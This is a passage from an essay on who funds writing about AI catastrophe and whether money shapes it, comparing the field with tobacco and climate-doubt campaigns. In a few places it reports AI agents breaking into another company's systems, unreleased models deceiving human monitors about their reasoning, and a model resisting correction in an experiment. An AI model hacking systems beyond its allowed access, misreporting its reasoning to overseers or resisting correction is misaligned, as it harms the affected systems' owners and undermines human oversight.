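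Muehlhauser's account contains one clear case of a donor's preference narrowing the field. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had told his team that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, had millions of dollars available for it and was short of promising proposals. A critic in the same discussion answered that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money the organisation influenced, so its refusal would discourage people from starting such projects. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team, but both agreed that the preference existed. If founders had learned which ideas the largest donor disliked, that could also explain the shortage of good proposals.

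### Supporting whole organisations

Climate donors on both sides put much of their money into organisations with permanent staff, and AI donors have done the same. Berger says that an organisation like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He adds that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in to analyse how its AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's funding years earlier had therefore helped determine who was available for that work.

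*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes closer ties at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its main funder, Tallinn, invested in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board advises on matters including the rating method. SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of interest. The article concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that a medical institute with such ties would have to disclose them whatever it concluded. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, is also the first author of Campos and Schiff's history of AI philanthropy, which is candid about the field's weaknesses and reports the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

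Some critics think the selection favours the companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to them. On this view, donors would rather support groups that test AI systems or advise on safer methods than groups that want to shut the companies down. The groups that want a halt would then stay small without anyone suppressing them.

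Muehlhauser, by contrast, wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that too few people criticised them. He said that grantees regularly advocated policies that nearly all the leading companies opposed, and that money had gone to hundreds of people who disagreed with his team on fundamental points, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Donors also differ from one another. The Future of Life Institute, which received a very large gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin, published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

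These are good reasons to doubt that the donors impose a single line, but they mostly concern the people who got money. Muehlhauser says that his organisation turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it considers, for many reasons, and that most outside guesses about those reasons are wrong. The organisation does not publish its refusals, so an outsider who counts the critics among its grantees still cannot tell whether a sceptic's proposal had the same chance of success as an equally good one from someone alarmed about AI.

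### Journalists and video makers

Donors also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, places journalists in newsrooms and pays them. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists funders including Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money. In an appeal for $6.4 million, the center planned to increase its fellowships from 16 to 20 in 2026, double its reporting grants to $800,000 and spend $500,000 on a trial of grants to newsrooms. The newsroom grants have since grown much faster than the rest. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the center has pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage by mainstream and independent outlets.

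Tarbell says that the newsrooms control what they publish, and no report has shown a donor dictating a story. The most likely effect of the funding is more coverage of AI. A newspaper that could afford one AI reporter now has two, and the second is funded by donors who think the subject deserves more attention. Readers see the newspaper's name on the article and may never look for the funder's. Tarbell's appeal also described the work it wanted to support as reporting on "transformative AI", a term that implies the technology will be very important.

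Tarbell publishes Transformer, which criticised AI safety researchers for their insularity. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Tarbell buys flattering coverage. A proper test would compare stories by Tarbell fellows with stories on the same events by other reporters at the same outlets, coding them much as Kennedy and Bero coded newspaper coverage of passive smoking.

AI companies pay newsrooms too. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft put up $5 million in cash and $5 million in software credits (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). Five metropolitan news organisations each got $500,000 to hire a fellow for two years. These fellows help newspapers use AI, while Tarbell's fellows report on it. A local paper that relies on the companies' software and money may become gentler towards them without being asked, so a reader who worries about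 either arrangement should worry about both.

Funding for videos is less well documented. Open Philanthropy has given grants to the animation channels Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, and the Future of Life Institute runs a programme that pays online creators to make material about AI risk. These videos can reach many more people than a technical report. They present arguments that others have worked out, so they make those arguments more familiar without adding evidence for them.

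### Did belief come before money?

The main argument about AI risk is much older than the grants, which suggests that donors did not buy these opinions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machines dominating people would come nearer as the machines grew more efficient. Open Philanthropy first made AI risk a major focus more than fifty years later.

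The history of Yudkowsky's institute is stronger evidence, because the belief contradicted the institute's original plan. He founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to speed up the development of highly capable AI. Campos and Schiff recount that it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such an AI could seriously harm people and even cause human extinction. The whole field then depended on modest gifts from a few private donors, and promising a breakthrough would have been a better way to raise money from technology investors.

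Other people have given up money to state the same belief. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and let him keep the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. His decision cost him less, because he was 75 and could have retired anyway.

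Some researchers outside the donors' circle also worry about AI risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the great majority of whom had no grant from the donors to protect. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts has itself taken money from the donors. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied, and those who already cared about the question may have been more likely to answer.

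This evidence counts strongly against bribery, because people who held a view before anyone paid for it, and who lost money by stating it, did not adopt it for the money. It does not count against industrial selection, in which funders favour people who already hold the view, as happened with Joel Morganroth and the heart-rhythm drugs.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 200 people are able to write seriously about the future of AI, and 40 of them think a catastrophe is likely while 160 do not. Without donors, one in twenty of each group writes about it full-time, which gives two alarmed writers and eight unalarmed ones. A donor then pays 30 more of the alarmed people to write full-time. Now 32 of the 40 full-time writers, or four-fifths, expect a catastrophe, although only a fifth of the people qualified to judge do. All 32 are sincere, and each could prove that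 they held the view before the first grant.

Kokotajlo's career after OpenAI fits this pattern. He started the AI Futures Project, a donation-funded nonprofit, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. The donors let him and several colleagues spend their working days on his opinion, though they did not give it to him.

The proportions in the example could also mislead in the other direction. Perhaps the 40 are alarmed because they have thought about the question longest. Unalarmed people may also write little about catastrophe because they find the subject dull, and many have well-paid jobs building AI. If so, some articles on that side are missing because of their likely authors' interests and jobs, not because of the donors. Either way, the comparison between the 32 and the eight unalarmed writers mostly reflects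 the donor's budget.

### A study nobody has done

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of AI risk writing by its authors' funding, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking. The accusations and the replies therefore rest on maps of grants, individual cases and funders' descriptions of their own work, none of which measures how conclusions vary with funding.

A researcher who wanted to measure a funding effect would have to choose a narrow question, such as whether advanced AI systems are likely to resist human control, and gather everything written on it between certain dates. Searching only for terms like "existential risk" and "alignment", which belong to the donors' side of the field, would miss many sceptics who discuss the same question in other language. The researcher would have to include reports and forum posts, because much of the influential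 work appears there, but should analyse them separately from journal articles, since academics who are not alarmed about AI rarely write forum posts.

The study should sort authors into at least four funding categories: those paid by donors concerned about catastrophe, those paid by AI companies, those paid by other foundations, and those with only a university or government salary. It should record shares as well as salaries and grants. Reports and blog posts seldom have a disclosure section, so the researcher would have to search for undisclosed ties, as Mandrioli and colleagues did in nutrition. Many authors would fall into two categories at once, such as an Anthropic employee who once held an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

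Assessors who did not know the authors or funders would then code the conclusions. They should code the size of the risk separately from the recommended response, rather than use a single scale from "safe" to "dangerous", because company researchers might agree with donor-funded ones that the danger is real but disagree about whether to stop building AI. Hiding the authors' identity would be harder than it was with reviews of tobacco smoke, since an experienced reader can often recognise the donor-funded community by its vocabulary. The researcher could reduce this problem by having assessors code short neutral summaries.

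If 60 per cent of unfunded papers called the risk serious, the study would need only about 80 papers in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Cochrane found for conclusions in medicine. The hard part might be finding 80 substantial papers by people with no tie to either the donors or the companies.

Even a large difference would leave the cause uncertain. Grants might have changed people's conclusions, donors might have chosen people who already agreed with them, or those who studied the question most closely might have become worried and then looked for funding. Comparing what people wrote before and after their first grant would help.

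The applications that funders turned down would help even more. Applicants who barely won a grant and those who barely missed one should be much alike at the start. If the successful applicants later became more alarmed than the others, the money probably changed their minds. If both groups kept their opinions but only the successful applicants went on publishing, the money affected who stayed in the field without changing their views. Coefficient Giving and the other large donors hold the records for this comparison, and they could give them to an independent researcher without publishing the applicants' names.

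## Three uses of the tobacco comparison in the dispute over AI

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts had 173 million views by the end of the month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling for slower development, and on 14 September President Trump called the danger "a HOAX". In the argument that followed, people on every side accused their opponents of buying public opinion, as the tobacco companies had tried to do.

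The accusation is older than Coxon's resignation, and its targets vary. Some critics say donors have paid for alarm. Others say AI companies and investors are paying for doubt, or that the companies spread the alarm themselves because it is good for business.

### Did donors manufacture the alarm?

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires in the effective altruism movement. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of the field and her estimate of its funding. As evidence that the funding had shaped public opinion, he cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, against 39 per cent in the United States.

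Much of what Sacks says about the money is true. A few donors have funded many of the researchers, congressional fellows, journalists and video makers who discuss AI catastrophe, and some people in the field work on persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering at a venue popular with the Bay Area's AI safety community, where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI wiping out humanity.

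Some donor-funded groups could also gain from the rules they favour. Amodei's essay proposed that the leading companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to their models. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) warns that such rules would turn groups like METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, into overseers. This concern is reasonable, since an organisation has an interest in a rule that would give it influence. The article is less convincing when it dwells on the METR chief executive's support for open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests.

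By September 2026 the accusation had become the White House's position. Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The administration ran an internet meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*), and Trump's allies tried to make Amodei the face of "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

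The polling is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the activities of a few American charities, and people in Canada and the Netherlands were about as doubtful as Americans in the same international survey. Extinction is also not the main reason people distrust AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Fortune (2026) reports that three series of polls found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned. In one recent survey, 77 per cent of people worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills.

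Donors could more plausibly have increased the fear of catastrophe itself. Forlini cites a September 2026 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Years of donor-funded articles and videos may have made that idea familiar. But the poll also followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents and warnings from the heads of the largest AI companies, so it is unclear how much the donors contributed.

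A hoax, by contrast, requires somebody to know that the claim is false. Many of the people concerned held their belief before anyone paid them for it, and Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he resigned. Even if he had planned the resignation with allies to get as much attention as possible, his warning would be no less likely to be true. Similarly, the agreement of some wealthy donors is not an argument for a risk, but, as Adelstein said, it also "isn't an argument against" one.

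### Are AI companies the new tobacco industry?

AI companies resemble cigarette makers more than charities do, because they profit from a product that may be dangerous. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared the two industries' funding of universities. They looked up the tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found the funding history of 33 who had published on the ethics of AI. Of these, 19 (58 per cent) had at some time received money from a large technology company. When student grants and past jobs were included, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie to such a company.

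They could not establish the direct funding of another 16 ethics researchers, so the true share could be between 39 and 71 per cent. They also found that 58 per cent of all the AI researchers with known funding had received company money. The companies therefore don't seem to have singled out people who wrote about ethics. They may have paid for AI research in general, though a researcher who depends on that money still has a reason not to offend them.

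Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove the companies meant to influence anyone, because no lawsuit has uncovered internal files like those of the tobacco industry. They chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which they hoped would make academics examine their own funding more closely. Their study mostly concerned fairness and discrimination, so it offers little evidence about how company money affects writing on AI catastrophe.

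The industry's recent political spending resembles tobacco lobbying more closely. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who want strict regulation of AI. By mid-October 2026 it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

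Its sister organisation, Build American AI, used less open methods. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, a marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, later linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One mocked "doomers", while the other posed as a doomer and posted violent messages. If the link is sound, the group was using a tobacco company's methods, because readers could not tell that the industry was behind either account.

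OpenAI says it has given these organisations no money or support, and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. He later cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. Lovely doubts that the separation means much, since Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped to set up Leading the Future, and congressional staff treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's.

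### Ten thousand tweets

Johnston also tried to find out who was behind the attacks on AI safety advocates after Coxon resigned. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article in the newsletter Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", claims that AI safety is linked to the "woke left", criticism of METR, and the argument that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary.

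All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups linked to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or Sacks's podcast. He concluded that industry figures had largely produced and amplified the backlash.

Johnston searched for critics' favourite phrases, so the sample would mostly contain critics. It can show which of them were loudest, but not how much of the public's scepticism came from people with industry ties. The sudden increase is also weak evidence of coordination, because thousands of strangers would have reacted to the same news in the same week. A useful comparison would apply the same method to the accounts that spread Coxon's warning and count how many had ties to AI safety donors.

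Johnston admits that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who thought the warnings were hype.

Johnston had better evidence of coordination in January, when *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. People reacting independently to the same news often agree but seldom use the same words. The similar wording suggests that somebody supplied a script, though it doesn't show who did or whether they paid.

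The industry is less united than the tobacco companies were. Anthropic backs Public First, a political organisation that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. Some of the money came from researchers at AI companies, and another group, Guardrails Alliance, raised $11.7 million with the support of technology workers. The $48 million includes individual gifts, so it is not directly comparable with Leading the Future's $28.4 million, but safety advocates were no longer the poorer side.

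Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, said he started donating because he feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence. Leading the Future's money seems to have had a limited silencing effect. Hashim and Irwin note that by October the group had spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. They write for Transformer, whose publisher takes money from AI safety donors, but much of their evidence comes from public election filings.

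Industry-backed groups have also funded alarm when it suited them. The TikTok campaign, for example, tried to make people more afraid of Chinese AI. And much scepticism about catastrophe has no connection with these groups. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence (Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). There is no reason to think that anyone paid for that view, though it became harder to hold in November, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

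### Do the warnings help to sell AI?

Tobacco executives said nobody had proved their product dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies say theirs might end civilisation. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that both messages protect companies from regulation. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the harm done by automated decisions. He writes that in early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In his view, talk of extinction made these problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built.

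Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised their voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the message was working than that they planned it together.

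Others think the warnings attract investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's January 2026 essay "a pitch deck", arguing that a technology powerful enough to threaten civilisation also sounds like an excellent investment. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared. The magazine adds that the essay's proposals, such as transparency laws and more research, are too modest for someone who believes civilisation could be in danger within a year or two.

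Coxon's resignation brought more arguments of this kind. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that talk of the apocalypse was drawing attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives got rich. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story that the industry itself had imposed. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work.

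The timing of the $30 billion is poor evidence. Companies usually take longer than seventeen days to negotiate an investment that large, and Anthropic raised money so often in 2026 that almost any essay would have appeared within a few months of a funding round. The proposals are better evidence, because what people are willing to give up is a better guide to their beliefs than what they write. But Amodei might believe in the danger and still ask for little because he thinks little is politically possible, or because he expects less careful rivals to take over if Anthropic stops.

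Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that some company leaders gave the same warnings long before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

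Alexander also claims that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey shows that the worry is common outside the companies, but he would need a separate figure for company staff to show that it is equally common inside them.

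Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all dismissed or played down the danger of extinction from AI, which they would be less likely to do if talk of extinction were simply good for business. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on makers of the largest AI models. Their opposition is hard to explain if they were using fear to obtain rules that would burden small rivals. Trump unintentionally raised the same difficulty by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

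The California bill fits Kayser-Bril's argument better, because he accuses the companies of wanting to talk about distant danger without accepting binding rules. Altman's record is also ambiguous. As OpenAI grew he spoke less about extinction, and in late 2023 he said he did not think it would happen, but in September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Either an opportunist or someone whose opinion changed as the technology did might have said all this. The leaders probably did not invent the fear for profit, but business interests may well influence when they express it and which remedies they support.

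### What the companies know

Tobacco companies expressed more doubt in public than their own research justified, and ExxonMobil's executives dismissed projections like those of its own scientists. If AI companies were instead promoting an invented danger, their internal papers would show executives privately dismissing the disasters they predicted in public.

Recent reporting suggests that the mood inside AI companies is worse than it appears in public. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. These models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.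 Employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

This is evidence against both Sacks and the critics who call the warnings a sales pitch. It gives some support to the comparison with tobacco companies, since customers may reasonably assume that a company would not keep building systems its own staff think are out of control. However, AI companies' leaders have also warned of the danger in public, which tobacco executives did not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

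Outsiders know the companies' general opinion but lack much of the evidence for it. Hashim and Irwin quote the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a friend at Anthropic who, citing inside information, expected AI to outperform humans at AI research within nine months. Patel replied that people who really believed this should publish the evidence. A company may have good reasons to withhold such evidence, such as keeping dangerous methods from rivals or criminals, but readers then have to take its warnings on trust.

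The sources in Mills are anonymous, and frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. Nobody outside the companies has seen a full set of their internal papers. It took lawsuits to reveal the tobacco companies' files. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children. That case may also bring out internal documents, although they would mostly concern harm to children rather than catastrophic risk.

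### Delay is easier than action

Opponents of AI regulation, like the tobacco companies, only need to delay new laws. This is easy in Congress because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Donors who want a new law may therefore have to spend far more than donors who want none, so their higher spending in 2026 does not show that they had more influence.

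For the same reason, alarm is hard for a cynical funder to use. Claims of danger have to hold up under years of scrutiny while legislators argue, whereas people spreading doubt can switch from one argument to another. Johnston counted nine arguments in the attacks he studied.

Kayser-Bril describes the one kind of alarm that, like doubt, can benefit companies even if nobody acts on it. The companies gain if fear of a future catastrophe keeps legislators from dealing with deepfakes or biased software. O'Connor and Freeborn describe a similar tactic, in which companies use accurate research into other causes of harm to distract people from the dangers of their product. AI companies, however, would be distracting people from one danger of their product with another.

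The evidence that this has happened is mixed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept rules on present harms such as discrimination and added duties for the makers of the most powerful models, so legislators dealt with both. The eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to children only a month after publicity about extinction peaked. But legislators and journalists have limited time, and no one has measured how much of it they have diverted from other subjects to catastrophe.

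### No count of deaths

People can say with some confidence that the tobacco industry manufactured doubt, because independent evidence settled whether smoking is harmful and anyone can compare the industry's statements with that answer. This test works only from about 1964, when scientists reached a consensus. For earlier years, the best evidence of dishonesty comes from the companies' own files.

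Writing on AI catastrophe is still at that earlier stage and may never leave it. In the survey Alexander cites, more than half of the researchers put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and a large minority put it lower. Estimates of 1 per cent and 50 per cent both have many qualified supporters. Neither is far enough from a settled conclusion for an observer to infer that money produced it. Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the alarm and the claim that industry manufactured the doubt therefore both need direct evidence, such as a script, a hidden payment or a private document that contradicts a public statement. So far the strongest evidence of this kind concerns the influencers and anonymous accounts linked to Build American AI.

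Some parts of the argument can be tested. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into another company's systems, which sceptics might once have called science fiction, but not that such agents could defeat every attempt to stop them. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, his critics will say he was wrong, but he could answer that the ability existed and nobody used it, or that the precautions worked. A more useful forecast would name a test and the date by which AI systems will pass it.

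### Which way do the shares push?

Almost any finding of harm would cost a cigarette company money, but a donor with shares in an AI company could gain from some responses to a warning about AI and lose from others. For example, a donor with $1 billion in shares would gain $100 million if a licensing law that burdened smaller rivals raised the share price by 10 per cent, and would lose $500 million if a halt to AI development halved it.

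If the writing this donor pays for makes the licensing law 10 percentage points more likely and a halt 1 point more likely, the donor gains $5 million on average (0.10 × $100 million − 0.01 × $500 million). If it makes a halt 4 points more likely instead, the donor loses $10 million on average. With these figures, the donor breaks even when the increase in the chance of a halt is one-fifth of the increase in the chance of the law. An outsider who knows only that the donor owns shares cannot tell which case applies. The outsider can learn more from which remedies the donor's grantees recommend and how the donor treats those who call for a halt.

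Shares slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay because a slower build-out could reduce demand for chips and construction materials, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This suggests that investors expected the warnings to cost the industry money. But one morning's prices are weak evidence, and a leading AI company could gain from strict rules even if its suppliers lost. Anthropic's successful flotation two months later shows that the warnings did not deter its investors, but it does not show whether the warnings attracted any.

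The investors behind Leading the Future have a more predictable interest. Strict rules would impose costs on many companies they own, so they normally gain if voters think the danger is exaggerated. But a rule that applied only to the largest developers could help smaller ones, and a serious accident in an unregulated industry could ruin them all. Still, the investors' interests resemble those of the cigarette companies more closely than the AI risk donors' interests do.

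### Five questions, five cases

The table applies the five questions from the start to the main cases. In the nutrition row, the donors are the funders of the Nutrition Science Initiative.

| Case | Who pays? | What can the payer gain? | What does the money buy? | Does anyone hide the payment or contrary knowledge? | Is there independent evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Cigarette companies, often through committees and law firms | Sales, and protection from lawsuits and regulation | Research on other causes, reviews, witnesses and publicity | Companies hid both | Yes, in counts of disease and death |
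| Climate doubt | Conservative donors and fossil fuel companies | Less regulation, and for some donors higher oil profits | Think tanks, books and lobbying | Many donors are anonymous, and ExxonMobil's public statements contradicted its own projections | Yes, in temperature records |
| Cause-funded nutrition research | Wealthy donors with nothing to sell | Success for a theory, and for one founder his reputation and book sales | Trials led by independent scientists, some of them sceptics | No sign of either | Yes, in controlled trials |
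| AI risk writing | Philanthropists, some with AI shares, and AI companies | Success for a cause, while shares may rise or fall | Full-time writers, fellowships, journalism and videos | Many grants are public, but companies withhold some test results | Only in part, from tests and incidents involving existing systems |
| Industry-backed AI scepticism | AI investors and executives | Fewer rules and higher profits | Election campaigns, influencers and social media posts | Some payments were hidden, but no document shows that the payers privately believe in the danger | Only in part, from the same tests and incidents |

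## What a reader may infer from who paid

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin, such as who paid for the work, is the genetic fallacy. Brad Rodu's criticism of the study of vaping and heart attacks was correct, for instance, even though tobacco money helped pay for his post. Readers may be tempted to judge claims about AI catastrophe by their funding because independent evidence is scarce.

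People also assume that anyone who reaches an unwelcome conclusion must have taken money for it. Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities before he said that anti-smoking groups were making inaccurate claims about the immediate effects of secondhand smoke on the heart. He recounts in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that critics accused him of taking tobacco money and that a discussion list on tobacco policy expelled him.

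### When the payer matters

Who paid for a study matters when readers have to take the author's word for things they can't check, such as the raw data, unreported results or choices made during the research. *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller, 2021) describes an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybirds in 2001. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that had eaten the corn were dead. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for them. A reader who saw only the second experiment might find nothing wrong with it, but knowing who employed the researcher would at least give them a reason to ask why it lasted seven days.

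*Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a survey in which 70 per cent of American adults thought scientists were more likely to withhold than to publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

A reader who distrusts a sponsor should usually give its findings less weight rather than ignore them. Suppose independent researchers report a good result for a drug with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 4. The manufacturer reports a good result with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.45 if it does not, a ratio of 2. If a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 that the drug works, a good independent result should raise it to 0.8. A good result from the manufacturer is weaker evidence, but it should still raise the reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.67.

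A bad result from the manufacturer should lower a reader's confidence in the drug more than a bad independent result. It divides the odds that the drug works by 5.5 (0.55 ÷ 0.1), while a bad independent result divides them by 4. These probabilities are invented, and a reader of real trials would have to estimate them from the sponsor effect in the trials' field.

### Arguments that readers can check

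In July 2026 the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. They explain in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) that technology companies now sponsor a lot of research on the ethics of AI. But philosophers mostly publish arguments, and a reader can check an argument without trusting its author, because its validity doesn't depend on who paid for it.

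Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken none of the industry's money, still thinks funding matters. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) accepts that a grant from Anthropic cannot make a sound argument unsound. But a funded author may neglect some questions, discuss weak objections at length while dismissing strong ones in a few sentences, or draw too strong a conclusion. A careful reader can catch an overstated conclusion by comparing it with the premises, but a missing objection is much harder to notice because the reader has to think of it first.

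Much AI risk writing combines argument with experiment. An article might argue that a system with the wrong goals would resist correction, and then cite a company's experiment in which a model did resist. Readers can examine the argument themselves, but they have to trust the company about the experiment. Someone without the training to follow the argument has to trust the author about that too, so the funding matters more to a beginner than to a specialist.

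### Thirty arguments against six

Suppose donors pay for 100 researcher-years arguing for a claim, and 30 of the resulting arguments survive review. Critics have had 10 researcher-years and produced six arguments that survive. A reader who counts arguments will favour the claim by five to one, but one who knows about the funding may divide by effort instead. The supporters produced 0.3 surviving arguments per researcher-year and the critics 0.6, which favours the critics by two to one.

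The second reader allowed for the money but assumed that the hundredth year of work is as productive as the first. Early arguments and objections are usually easier to find. If the number of arguments grows with the square root of the effort, the supporters would have had between nine and ten after their first ten years, more than the critics' six. Given 100 years, the critics would have 19 rather than 60. With these figures, the critics would produce more arguments than the supporters at equal effort only if doubling the effort produces at least 62 per cent more arguments. A reader has no good way to know that rate for a subject like AI risk.

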